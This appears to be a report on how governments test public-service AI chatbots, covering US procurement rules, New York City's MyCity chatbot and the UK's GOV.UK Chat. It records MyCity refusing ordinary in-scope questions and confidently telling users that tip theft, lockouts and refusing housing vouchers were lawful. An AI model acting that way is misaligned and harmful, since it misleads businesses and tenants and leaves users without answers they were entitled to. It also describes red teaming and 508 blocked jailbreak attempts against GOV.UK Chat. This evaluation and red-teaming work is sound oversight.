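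Major developers already produce most of the required documents for all their customers, so complying adds little work. These documents describe the model but don't cover how it will work with the agency's own pages.

An agency may ask for further disclosures if it needs them, such as the results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations, scores for honesty and accuracy, the instructions that guide the model when information is contradictory, and any filters added by a reseller. OMB notes that agencies may need this extra documentation for assistants that serve the public. A reseller may be unable to provide it without the developer's cooperation. OMB also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

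Both lists contain only disclosures. The vendor reports the tests it has already run, if any, and M-26-04 does not require the vendor or the agency to run more. This is an odd result for the truth-seeking principle, because an assistant that gives a veteran the wrong deadline has arguably violated it, yet the agency can judge compliance from paperwork without asking the assistant about deadlines.

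To catch violations later, OMB required agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, and include a process for "agency users" to report outputs that violate the principles. This process is separate from the vendor's feedback inbox and does not have to be open to the public. It works only if the person who reads a false answer recognizes it as false.

New contracts must include terms on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should add these terms to existing contracts before extending them. They should also make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

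### GSA's standard contract clause

GSA's clause gives the government more specific rights. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and covered all AI. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that a June revision removed the government's license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and allowed vendors to withhold trade secrets from their documentation.

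GSA released the final text of the clause at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19. It is a class deviation, meaning that GSA departs from its regulations for a whole category of contracts before completing formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause is effectively policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA also planned to include it in a November 6 update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.

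*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the products the clause covers, which include chatbots, agents and document tools that handle government data and have a language model as a material feature. The clause overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's standard license, so a vendor should not be able to rely on a license term that forbids customers to benchmark its product.

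Will reports that the clause lets the government run automated tests on the model for truthfulness, bias, safety and other factors. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) adds that the government can run its benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users. The agency can therefore test the whole assistant, including its documents and filters, whereas the documents under M-26-04 describe only the model.

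The clause gives agencies a right but does not require them to use it. It also refers to automated tests, which can be unreliable when a second model grades the answers. The vendor has to make only "best efforts" to supply the tools for testing the live system, which is a weaker obligation than M-25-22's requirement to provide access and time.

The clause also requires a vendor to make reasonable efforts, before replacing a model, to give the agency access to the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days if the new one is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. Zava recommends running the same questions through both and comparing the answers, failures, speed and cost. This is feasible in 30 days with automated scoring, but expert marking is harder to fit in. At the pace of the specialists who reviewed the Icelandic EU service, a team would mark about 240 answers in 30 days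 and 120 in 15. Even if the team found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.25% for the major version and 2.5% for the minor one.

The window can also shrink if another company controls the model's retirement. The vendor then only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. This will be common because many agencies buy through resellers and integrators.

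Vendors must also report any material change that makes answers less truthful, weakens guardrails or increases bias. They have seven days to do so, but Zava points out that the period starts when the vendor identifies the change. An assistant could give worse answers for weeks before then. The report must explain how the vendor evaluated the change and what harm it found, which would at least help the agency choose questions for a retest.

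For systems that record their intermediate steps, the vendor must provide a summary that includes the retrieval sources. Testers could use it to see whether a wrong answer came from a missing page or from the model misreading the right one.

On truthfulness, GSA requires only that the vendor use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. This standard applies to the vendor's conduct, so a vendor could meet it even if its product gave many wrong answers. An agency that wants a maximum error rate has to write one into the contract.

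The right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content" is vaguer still. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but said she does not know exactly what the phrase means (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Testers would have the same difficulty, since they cannot agree on which answers are correct when nobody has defined the fault. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a better balance than the drafts but warned that an administration could still use the text's broad wording to put political pressure on vendors.

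### What a security authorization examines

M-25-22 sets one condition for launch without the qualifier "where practicable." If an AI system operates as a federal information system, an agency official must grant it an authorization to operate before deployment. OMB bases this requirement on general federal information security law, which long predates agencies' use of chat assistants.

Cloud vendors often provide evidence of their security through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. A provider goes through a security assessment once, and agencies can reuse the results. Assessors check, among other things, who can log in, how the provider encrypts data, whether it fixes known weaknesses, what activity it logs and how it recovers from an attack or an outage.

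Security authorization does not assess whether an assistant's answers are correct. Federal law defines information security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. "Integrity" here means guarding against improper alteration or destruction, not accuracy. An outdated page that nobody has tampered with still has its integrity, so a fully authorized assistant can repeat an old rule to everyone who asks.

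Security testing and red teaming overlap. For example, tricking an assistant into revealing another person's records is misuse, and it also exposes a security fault. But an assistant that resists every such attempt may still get ordinary questions wrong. A FedRAMP authorization is evidence that agencies can trust a vendor with their data, but they need other evidence that its assistant answers questions correctly.

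The table separates what vendors supply from what someone must test.

| Rule | What the vendor supplies | What someone must test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Access and time for the agency's evaluations, and a description of its own testing | Competing proposals, as far as practicable, plus the tests in M-25-21 if the use is high-impact |
| M-26-04 | Four basic documents or resources, and more if the agency asks | Nothing |
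| GSA clause | Notice of harmful changes, temporary access to new models, and documentation of bias testing on request | Nothing, although the government may run automated tests |
| Security authorization | Evidence of security controls | Security, but not the accuracy of answers |

### Light requirements and the timing of risk assessment

The government has good reasons to keep the requirements light. OMB wants more vendors to compete for federal work, which should lower prices and make agencies less dependent on one supplier. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* reports that agencies are to handle AI accountability through their existing technology processes to avoid adding bureaucracy. GSA officials said at a July listening session that they wanted to protect data while helping agencies adopt AI quickly, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

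The speed of approval matters because models are not available for long. Zava gives the example of a Claude model whose retirement Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026, 61 days before the retirement date. An agency that takes six months to approve a model may finish just as the vendor withdraws it.

Contractors also complained about the cost of compliance. The Professional Services Council asked GSA to phase in the June draft and reduce its burdens (PSC 2026). After the final version came out, Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, told Will that parts of it could still deter companies from selling to the government.

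The complaint about duplicated paperwork is persuasive for documents about the model. If forty agencies buy the same model, forty questionnaires about its training add cost but no new information. The complaint is much less persuasive for tests of the finished assistant. A benefits office and a tax office that rent the same model load different documents and receive different questions, so neither can rely on the other's score. Agencies could share the vendor's documents and still run their own tests.

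Critics also complain that agencies cannot easily tell when to assess risk. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026) repeats an earlier finding by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, that agencies and vendors found it hard to navigate Biden-era AI guidance on top of the general purchasing rules. They had particular difficulty working out at what stage of a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments.

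Under M-25-22, the agency makes an initial judgment about high-impact uses when it defines its needs, tests the proposals before choosing one, and reconsiders the risks before the award. M-25-21 then requires an impact assessment and tests before a high-impact system goes into use. Even with these steps, the agency has the most bargaining power before the award, when the assistant does not yet exist, and may discover serious faults only after it has committed the money.

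A contract can make final acceptance depend on the finished assistant's score on questions the vendor has never seen. OMB strongly encourages performance-based contracts, so nothing prevents such a term. The agency would have to write the questions, choose the pass mark and judge the answers itself. Langevin expects that well-funded agencies may manage the work the current rules leave to them, while smaller ones may struggle, including some whose tools matter most to people on low incomes.

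## New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City put the MyCity chatbot, an assistant for business owners, online in September 2023 and took it down in early 2026. During that time, reporters showed that the chatbot was advising landlords and employers to break the law, and the city changed the chatbot's model and widened its scope. Auditors looking for evidence of testing found that the city's record of a 2023 test was one page long.

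The assistant was part of MyCity, a portal that Mayor Eric Adams wanted New Yorkers to use for all city services. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) led the work with the Department of Small Business Services and outside contractors. The assistant ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages about opening and running a business.

Mayor Adams presented the chatbot to the public on October 16, 2023. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), he warned that AI tools pick up misinformation when they search the whole internet. He said the city had prevented this by limiting the chatbot to city pages, so users would get "the accurate and correct information". But an assistant that searches only trusted pages can still give wrong answers.

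The only checking officials described that day came from business owners. Matthew Fraser, the chief technology officer, said the city had used the business community to make sure the site was right, and Kevin Kim, the small business commissioner, thanked an advisory commission for its help with user research. Owners can judge whether a site is easy to use, but they are much less able to judge whether its legal answers are correct, since many of them would use it to learn the law.

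### The reporters' tests

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, published its tests with the local newsroom THE CITY on March 29, 2024. The article, republished as The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), quotes several short, plain questions from the tests, including "are buildings required to accept section 8 vouchers?", which refers to the federal program that helps low-income tenants pay rent. The table compares the assistant's answers with the law as the article describes it.

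| Question | Assistant's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers or other rental assistance? | No | Yes, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, although employers can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law from 2020 |
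| Must employers tell staff about schedule changes? | No regulations exist | Regulations do exist |
| May a funeral business conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under federal trade rules |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | No, if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |

Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, a legal aid group, got the last answer when she tested the assistant after The Markup contacted her. The assistant also told her that landlords could charge any rent they liked, although the city has many rent-stabilized apartments.

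The correct rule on vouchers was on a city website. The news site Quartz pointed to a page explaining that discrimination over a lawful source of income has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. Either that page was not among the business pages the assistant searched, or the search missed it. Testing the retriever separately would have shown which of these happened.

The tips answer went wrong differently, by drawing a false conclusion from a correct rule. Wilkins, in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*, quotes the reply, which said that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, and that the employer could "therefore" take a portion. A duty to report tips does not determine who owns them. Most likely, the system fetched a page about payroll reporting as the closest match, and the model made up the rest. An output filter that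 compared each statement with the sources should have stopped that conclusion. A marker who did not know labor law might have passed it because it came after a real rule.

The assistant was also still giving the minimum wage as $15 an hour in April 2024, according to a wire story carried by the 21st Century Chronicle, although it had been $16 since the start of the year. This looks like the result of an outdated page, but the old figure could also have come from the model's training data.

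The Markup repeated the voucher question because the assistant gave inconsistent answers. One reporter had received the correct answer, but when ten staff members asked, all were wrongly told "no". If these eleven tries were independent and the assistant stayed the same throughout, a rough calculation gives 95% confidence that at least about 64% of its answers to this question were wrong. If it behaved the same way before launch, a tester who asked once would probably have found the fault, and one who asked three times would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it.

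These findings do not give an overall error rate, because The Markup chose subjects where a wrong answer would matter and did not publish the total number of questions it asked. OTI replied that the assistant had already given "thousands of people" timely and accurate answers, but provided no figures to support this. Both accounts could be true, since an assistant can answer most questions correctly and still fail nearly every time on questions about vouchers.

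### The city's objections to the tests

Fabien Levy, the deputy mayor for communications, objected that many of the reporters' questions were unrelated to small business. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024), OTI also stressed that the site told people to use it only for business-related content.

This objection is weak. Tips, cash payments and work schedules are routine matters for a restaurant, and Adams himself agreed at an April press conference that the scheduling question was a small business question. Renting out apartments is also a business. The city had advertised the assistant as a way to comply with regulations and avoid fines, so questions about what the law allows were its intended use. Even if the housing questions were off-topic, they were predictable misuse, and the assistant should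 have declined them or referred the user elsewhere instead of giving confident false answers.

The city's other defence was the disclaimer. When the article appeared, a small note warned that the assistant might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", but the same page described it as a source of official business information. Within days the city strengthened the warning, calling the assistant a beta product and telling users to double-check its answers through the links and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. Reporters then asked the assistant whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*.

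A warning like this also defeats much of the tool's purpose. At the launch, Kim had promised owners that they would never again have to search page after page for information. Users who followed the new advice would have to do that, and in The Markup's tests the assistant often gave no links to check.

### The argument for improving a tool in public

On April 2, 2024, a reporter asked Adams why the assistant was still online. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2024), he replied that developers should test a tool as much as they can but "can't stay in the lab forever". He said they will always learn more from real use, and that the problems they find might justify taking the tool down or might be fixable. He wanted people to "kick the tires", and said the city had given the whole article to its developers.

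The premise is sound, and NIST's field tests of chat applications support it, but the argument excuses only faults that a competent tester would have missed. City agencies enforce many of the rules that the assistant got wrong, so their own staff could have written the questions and the correct answers. They could have run those questions without access to the underlying model or its training data, which Microsoft treated as "proprietary to the vendor", as Brennan (2024) told the City Council in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*.

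Public use was also a poor way to find these errors. The assistant had been open to everyone for about five months when the article appeared. Maria Torres-Springer, the deputy mayor for economic development, urged users to send feedback so that the tool could improve. But an owner who asks whether she may keep her workers' tips usually doesn't know the rule, so she has no reason to report a wrong answer. People who already knew the law or looked it up found most of the errors on record. One business owner did notice inaccuracies and told the head of a restaurant trade group.

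Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared the assistant to MapQuest, an early online map service that sent drivers the wrong way before it improved. But the assistant's errors can take longer to discover than a wrong turn. A landlord who turns away a tenant with a voucher may not learn of the mistake until someone files a complaint, and by then the tenant has lost the apartment. Nobody knows whether anyone acted on the assistant's false answers.

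Officials also kept calling the assistant a pilot, but they did not limit how many people could use it or how long the pilot would run. OTI later told auditors that it had no plans to move the assistant out of beta testing. The city could have opened the tool in stages, as the United Kingdom did with GOV.UK Chat, and learned from real questions while putting far fewer people at risk.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible" in Offenhartz (2024), *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. Jevin West of the University of Washington added that people trust government differently than they trust a private company, which makes bad advice more dangerous. Only weeks earlier, at a panel in March, Kim had said that the city could not risk losing the public's trust "even one time".

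### Whether the assistant improved

The assistant showed little sign of improvement in the first week, although Adams's argument also implies that a tool will get better once its faults are known. On April 3, Offenhartz reported, it suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or refusing to cut their dreadlocks. It also said a restaurant could serve rat-bitten cheese after assessing the damage and informing customers. It was still wrong about cash on April 4, six days after the article. A fixed test set that included the published questions would have shown the developers within minutes which errors remained.

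Later changes were more substantial. At a Council hearing in September 2024, Fraser said that OTI had moved the assistant from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, and had added safeguards, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that by 2026 the city had improved some answers but had also apparently restricted the questions the assistant would take. Declining a question about tips prevents illegal advice, but unlike a better answer, it leaves the owner's question unanswered.

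The city had no public measurement of how much either change had helped. In October 2024, a year after the launch, Council Member Erik Bottcher asked Alex Foard of OTI about the assistant's accuracy and testing. Foard cited improvements but had no figures and said he would need to consult the team, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy and effectiveness* (2024). In March 2025, the city expanded the assistant to cover the content of 311, its general information service.

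### What the auditors found

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025) on MyCity gives the fullest account of the city's testing. The Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, released it on December 30, 2025. Most of the audit concerns the wider portal, on which the city had spent more than $100 million. OTI disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations.

OTI included a one-page summary of the 2023 test with its formal response to the draft audit. The auditors could not tell from it whether the testers had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often they had tested. The auditors do not report whether the test took place before the September launch. The testing may have been sound, but the summary lacked the detail needed to repeat the test after the change of model and compare the results.

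The city had much more exact rules for speed. Its written policy on testing public-facing applications required pages to respond in under three seconds on average and under five seconds in 90% of cases before deployment. Forms and web services had limits of 30 and 50 seconds, and the policy also set a limit for uploading a picture of about 2.92 megabytes. The quality assurance director and the project managers had to approve the results. The application also had to function as expected during the test, but the auditors cite no criterion for whether an assistant's answers were correct.

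OTI and the auditors also disagreed about whether the assistant met those speed limits. OTI's scans showed that the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load, and that the slowest tenth of answers to 311 questions took at least 12.4 to 16.2 seconds. The auditors applied the limits for simple pages and concluded that the assistant had failed. OTI replied in the response attached to the New York City Comptroller's report that these were complex transactions, so the 30- and 50-second limits applied and the assistant had passed. Because the limits were in writing, an outsider can see that the dispute is about which ones apply. The two sides also disagreed about which questions to count when measuring accuracy.

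The auditors ran some questions themselves. They asked whether a restaurant could put out its trash five feet from the property line, and the assistant replied that it had no information because it only covered New York City government topics. When they repeated the question word for word, it answered in detail. Small changes to a question could also change the answer, even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC". The assistant gave no useful answer about a summer camp "for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail about one "for 5 year old kid". The auditors noted that this could disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

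OTI answered that generative AI can respond differently to the same question. This is true, and it is a reason to ask each important question several times during testing. The responses also differed in substance, since one user would have received an answer and another would not.

OTI also complained that the auditors relied on "isolated examples without proportional context". This is a fair criticism regarding error rates, because the auditors do not report how many questions they asked and acknowledge that their results cannot be projected to all of the assistant's answers. But the examples prove that the faults existed. They also cast doubt on OTI's monitoring, because its weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses. The auditors found inconsistency by asking a question twice, and staff who review a log one answer at a time will rarely see it.

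The final recommendation was that OTI should probe the assistant for flaws through structured red teaming. OTI replied that it already did so, but the work it described consisted of weekly reviews of answers and monitoring for spam, offensive content and fraud. Those checks are useful for a running service, though they cover only what users happened to ask. In its reply, OTI gave no count, examples or results of deliberate attempts to make the assistant fail.

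### The accuracy dispute

OTI claimed that the assistant was consistently over 95% accurate from week to week, and elsewhere in the same response gave a range of 95% to 99%. The New York City Comptroller's auditors recalculated the August 2025 figures and got 84.8% to 92.7%. Both calculations used OTI's judgments of which answers were accurate, but with different denominators.

OTI divided by the number of prompts in a category called "User Prompts Recorded (Q&R)", while the auditors divided by all the questions that users had asked. If *A* is the number of accurate answers, *R* the number of recorded prompts and *N* the number of questions asked, the two rates are related by

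$$\frac{A}{N}=\frac{A}{R}\times\frac{R}{N}.$$

In a hypothetical week, users ask 1,000 questions, the system records 900 of them, and staff judge 860 of the answers accurate. For the same answers, OTI's method gives 860/900, or 95.6%, while the auditors' method gives 860/1,000, or 86%.

The real gap was similar in size. If OTI's own figure for the worst week of August was between 95% and 99%, about 11% to 14% of that week's questions were missing from its denominator.

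The audit does not explain what happened to the missing questions, so it is unclear which rate is better. The auditors' method counts them all as failures, which is right if the assistant gave no answer to a proper question, but wrong if the missing entries were spam or the system failed to log a good answer. OTI's method leaves them out, which is accurate only if they resemble the rest. In the invented week, accuracy could be anywhere from 86%, if all 100 missing answers were bad, to 96%, if all were good.

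There is some reason to suspect that OTI did not count refusals in its accuracy rate. Its reports for July and August 2025 show the assistant refusing questions about trash collection, business licenses and cash assistance, all of which it should have answered. In one group of 48 questions that staff analyzed, it failed to answer 23 about government services and programs, including who the mayor was. If OTI excluded refusals like these from the denominator, its accuracy rate would have risen as the assistant became less helpful.

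OTI's staff decided which answers were accurate, so changing the denominator does not correct any mistakes in their judgments. The auditors also note that the accuracy rate did not include responses marked "Room for Improvement". If partly wrong answers went into that category, both rates could be too high.

Either side could have settled most of this with little work. Users asked about 2,200 questions in July and August, or roughly 35 a day. Someone who knew the rules could have drawn 200 of them at random, including from those missing from OTI's records, and marked the answers. If about 90% were correct, the estimate would have been accurate to within about four percentage points, which is enough to tell 95% from 85%. Over those two months, about 110 answers would have been incorrect at 95% accuracy and about 330 at 85%.

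### What the user ratings measure

The auditors and OTI also disagreed over feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In July and August 2025, 70 users clicked one of them, and 50 of those clicks were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction. OTI replied that negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses. Dividing 50 by 2,200 gives about the same figure, so both percentages are probably based on much the same 50 clicks.

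Neither figure is an error rate. OTI's figure counts everyone who did not click as satisfied, although most people ignore feedback buttons whether the answer was good or bad. The auditors' figure covers only about 3% of the questions, and annoyed users may be much more likely to click. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users clicked, 71% negative feedback would mean that about 20% of users were dissatisfied.

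User ratings would not reliably show whether the chatbot's answers were correct, even if every user gave one. A restaurant owner who wants to stop taking cash might well give a thumbs-up to the false answer that he can, and a thumbs-down to the correct one. The ratings are still useful for choosing which answers to check first.

### The end of the service

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on January 1, 2026, two days after the audit came out. On January 28 he held a press conference about a $12 billion budget shortfall over two fiscal years, which his office blamed on his predecessor (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Details "Adams Budget Crisis"*, 2026). When reporters asked what he might cut, he named the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. His spokesperson confirmed that week that the city would take it down but had no date yet,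 according to The Markup.

The chatbot was offline by February 4, when The Markup updated its article to confirm the closure. A notice on the page said the beta test had ended and directed visitors to the city's main website.

A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested cutting the assistant to save money. The decision was not prompted by a failed test. Mamdani admitted that the saving, about 0.004% of the shortfall, could not close the gap. The foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000, and nobody had made clear what the assistant cost to run. Under Adams, the city had kept it online through two years of known errors without stating publicly what error rate would be too high.

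A bill introduced in the City Council on February 12 would require that 200 members of the public review each app, website or digital platform that a city agency develops to deliver services (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 683*, 2026). These reviewers would ask an assistant many questions its developers had not thought of. But most of them would not know whether an employer may keep tips, so the agency would still need someone who knows the law to check the answers.

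## The United Kingdom's GOV.UK Chat

In late 2023, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the UK central government website GOV.UK, tested an assistant with 1,000 invited users. New York had opened its own chatbot to every business owner in the city shortly before. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer business questions from official web pages. New York kept its chatbot online even after reporters exposed its errors, while GDS decided its assistant was not accurate enough and did not release it until 2026.

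### The prototype and its first users

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first version of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and tested it in five phases of a couple of weeks each. According to its report *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the team studied the results of each phase before deciding on the next, and kept the first three inside government. Colleagues from across government acted as the red team. Some of their attacks worked, so GDS added safeguards. Experts also marked the answers and the GOV.UK pages the system had retrieved, which helped GDS choose the best combination of components.

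A dozen users tried the assistant in the fourth phase, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) describes the results only as positive. For the fifth phase, it invited 1,000 people who were running or starting a business. Content designers, who write GOV.UK's guidance, had prepared questions and ideal answers to compare with the assistant's. In replies to readers of GDS's *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024), lead data scientist Matthew Gregory said the team had tried using a second model as a judge but based its published results on experts' marks.

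Of the 157 people whose survey responses GDS analysed, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The experts were more critical, and the answers fell short of the accuracy GDS wanted for GOV.UK. A few answers contained hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The system could not answer some questions because it passed whole pages to the model and the relevant page was too long. GDS did not say how accurate the answers were or how accurate they needed to be.

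It also found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. This is a problem for any agency that relies on a disclaimer, as New York did, because the official branding that attracts people to the tool also leads some of them to discount the warning.

### Six criteria and three kinds of checks

After the early tests, the Government Digital Service set six criteria for judging later versions:

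1. Groundedness: the answer keeps strictly to the GOV.UK content that the system retrieved.
2. Relevance and answer rate: the assistant addresses the question and handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
3. Factual accuracy: every fact matches GOV.UK.
4. Factual completeness: the answer includes all the necessary details.
5. Reliability: the assistant performs consistently and gives consistent answers.
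6. Reputational safety: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate output.

Each new version was supposed to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others. That rule makes it harder to raise accuracy by refusing difficult questions, because the answer rate would fall.

GDS tests GOV.UK Chat against the criteria in three ways, which it calls pillars. In automated evaluation, the team reruns test sets after each change and a second model scores the answers. In manual evaluation, experts from GDS and other departments read and mark real conversations, and red teams attack the system. Live monitoring flags possible problems in daily use for a person to review.

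An October 2025 transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes GDS, lists the scores that the automated judge produces. The two most informative are factual precision, the share of the answer's facts that are right, and factual recall, the share of the ideal answer's facts that the assistant included. For the resident whose parking permit expired six weeks ago, the ideal answer contains three facts: the renewal period is 30 days, the resident now needs a new permit, and people who were in hospital are exempt. If the assistant gives only the first two facts, it scores 100% for precision and 67% for recall. If it gives all three but also invents a fee, it scores 75% for precision and 100% for recall.

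A team that looks at both scores can tell whether it needs to stop the model from making things up or from leaving things out. GDS has not published its test sets, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests.

### The trial on business pages

By November 2024, the Government Digital Service (GDS) had moved the assistant to OpenAI's newer GPT-4o models and added an introduction for new users, links for checking each answer, and guardrails that determine which questions the assistant should answer. *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) adds that specialists at HMRC, the UK tax authority, scored the answers as the team revised the system. GDS reported that accuracy improved consistently, but again gave no figures.

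The trial that month was still restricted. The Government Digital Service (GDS) linked to it from selected business pages (30, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*) and admitted people from a waiting list. It planned for up to 15,000 users and got 10,136. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of this trial and those of a later pilot in the GOV.UK phone app.

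| Stage | Users | Questions they asked | Questions or answers GDS reviewed for quality | Survey responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not stated | A sample of unstated size | 157 |
| Web trial, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | 1,084 | 576 |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 1,338 | 45 |

During the web trial, researchers also watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each and asked 15 others to keep a diary for a week. These methods can show where people get stuck, which someone marking transcripts may miss. Users told GDS that the assistant saved them time and, for some, replaced a phone call.

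The main fault that GDS reports from this trial is that the assistant left some questions unanswered because people phrased them in ways it could not answer with confidence. GDS changed the assistant so that it asks a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous. The revised system first sorts each message into a type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK can answer, and then chooses how to respond. If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer and points to the closest guidance.

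GDS also rebuilt retrieval. The software now splits pages at their headings, turning about 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 passages, and ranks the passages partly by document type. The team avoided fixes aimed at single questions because the assistant has to cover hundreds of thousands of pages. Such fixes can also mislead testers, since an assistant patched for every published error will pass a test made of those errors but may still get similar questions wrong.

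### The app pilot

For the next stage, GDS replaced OpenAI's technology with Anthropic's Claude and opened the assistant to questions on every subject that GOV.UK covers. DSIT limited the pilot to 2,000 users, who would lose access after four weeks. New York also called its assistant a pilot but did not limit the number of users or the duration.

GDS distributed the test version through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps, so all 641 participants had an Apple device and were willing to install test software. People with little confidence online, who may need help from government most, were probably rare among them. The earlier trial drew on business users, so neither group closely resembles the general public.

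In a survey after the pilot, 73% of app users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. If these percentages come from the 45 responses that GDS analysed, each could be off by about 14 percentage points. Both are almost the same as in 2023, although GDS had since changed the model twice and rebuilt much of the system. Experts and automated tests recorded a gain in accuracy, but users' opinions evidently did not improve with it, perhaps because people notice delays more readily than errors.

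Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds, partly because the newer models were more powerful but slower. GDS tested four answer speeds with 144 people, who accepted the delay but were happier with simulated faster answers. GDS could let users start reading sooner by showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of its guardrails. It decided to put accuracy ahead of speed, the opposite of the order in New York's written standards.

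### The AI Security Institute and the 508 attempts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies serious risks from advanced AI. It is part of DSIT, like GDS, so its testers came from outside the project but within the same department.

Before the November 2024 trial, the Government Digital Service (GDS) consulted two government teams, the AI Safety Institute and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, about jailbreaking, or manipulating a model into producing inappropriate or harmful output. GDS said that jailbreaking had already occurred in its internal tests and that it had strengthened the guardrails in response. Both teams later took part in red teaming.

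This work informed the guardrails before and after the model. GDS also consulted content designers and lawyers on them. In the second layer, another model checks the draft's tone and quality, and whether any of it amounts to advice, which the assistant is not supposed to give. GDS has not published AISI's attacks, their success rate or the specific changes that followed, so outsiders cannot judge how much the red teaming improved the guardrails. DSIT reports only that AISI and a separate security test, completed in September 2025, found the assistant resilient overall. Both assessments included a warning that nobody could guarantee every future attack would fail.

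GDS then counted 508 jailbreak attempts "during the two pilots" and reported that the guardrails had stopped them all. The wording suggests that the pilots' users made these attempts, and nothing in GDS's account indicates that the count includes AISI's red teaming. GDS does not identify the people, however, and some may have been professionals who joined out of curiosity. If each attempt was a single message, the attempts made up about 2% of the pilots' 26,508 questions.

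Attempts by ordinary users are good evidence about ordinary misuse but weaker evidence about skilled attackers, to whom the rule of three does not apply. GDS also does not explain how it identified attempts. If GDS used the guardrails to count attempts, a successful attack they missed would not appear among the 508 or the failures.

### What 90% accuracy means

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, and credits its data scientists and better models. It does not say when it ran the first benchmark or which questions it used, and the early versions dealt mainly with business. The two figures may therefore come from different questions as well as different systems.

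Assessors, helped by automated tools, rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The reason for a failure is often that the assistant dealt with only part of the question, so 90% accuracy does not mean that one answer in ten is false.

GDS gives an accuracy rate of 90% and an answer rate of 88% for in-scope questions. If both figures describe the same questions, the accuracy rate must exclude those that got no answer, since otherwise it could not exceed 88%. Out of 1,000 in-scope questions, about 120 would then get no answer, 88 would get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 792 would get one that met the standard, which is 79% of questions rather than 90%. GDS published both rates, so readers can calculate this themselves. New York's auditors had to reconstruct a similar figure from the city's records.

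If the current version had answered all of the pilots' roughly 26,000 questions at these rates, and all had been in scope, about 2,300 answers would have fallen short. GDS does not say how many failures are partial answers. If 70% were, roughly 700 answers would still have been plainly wrong.

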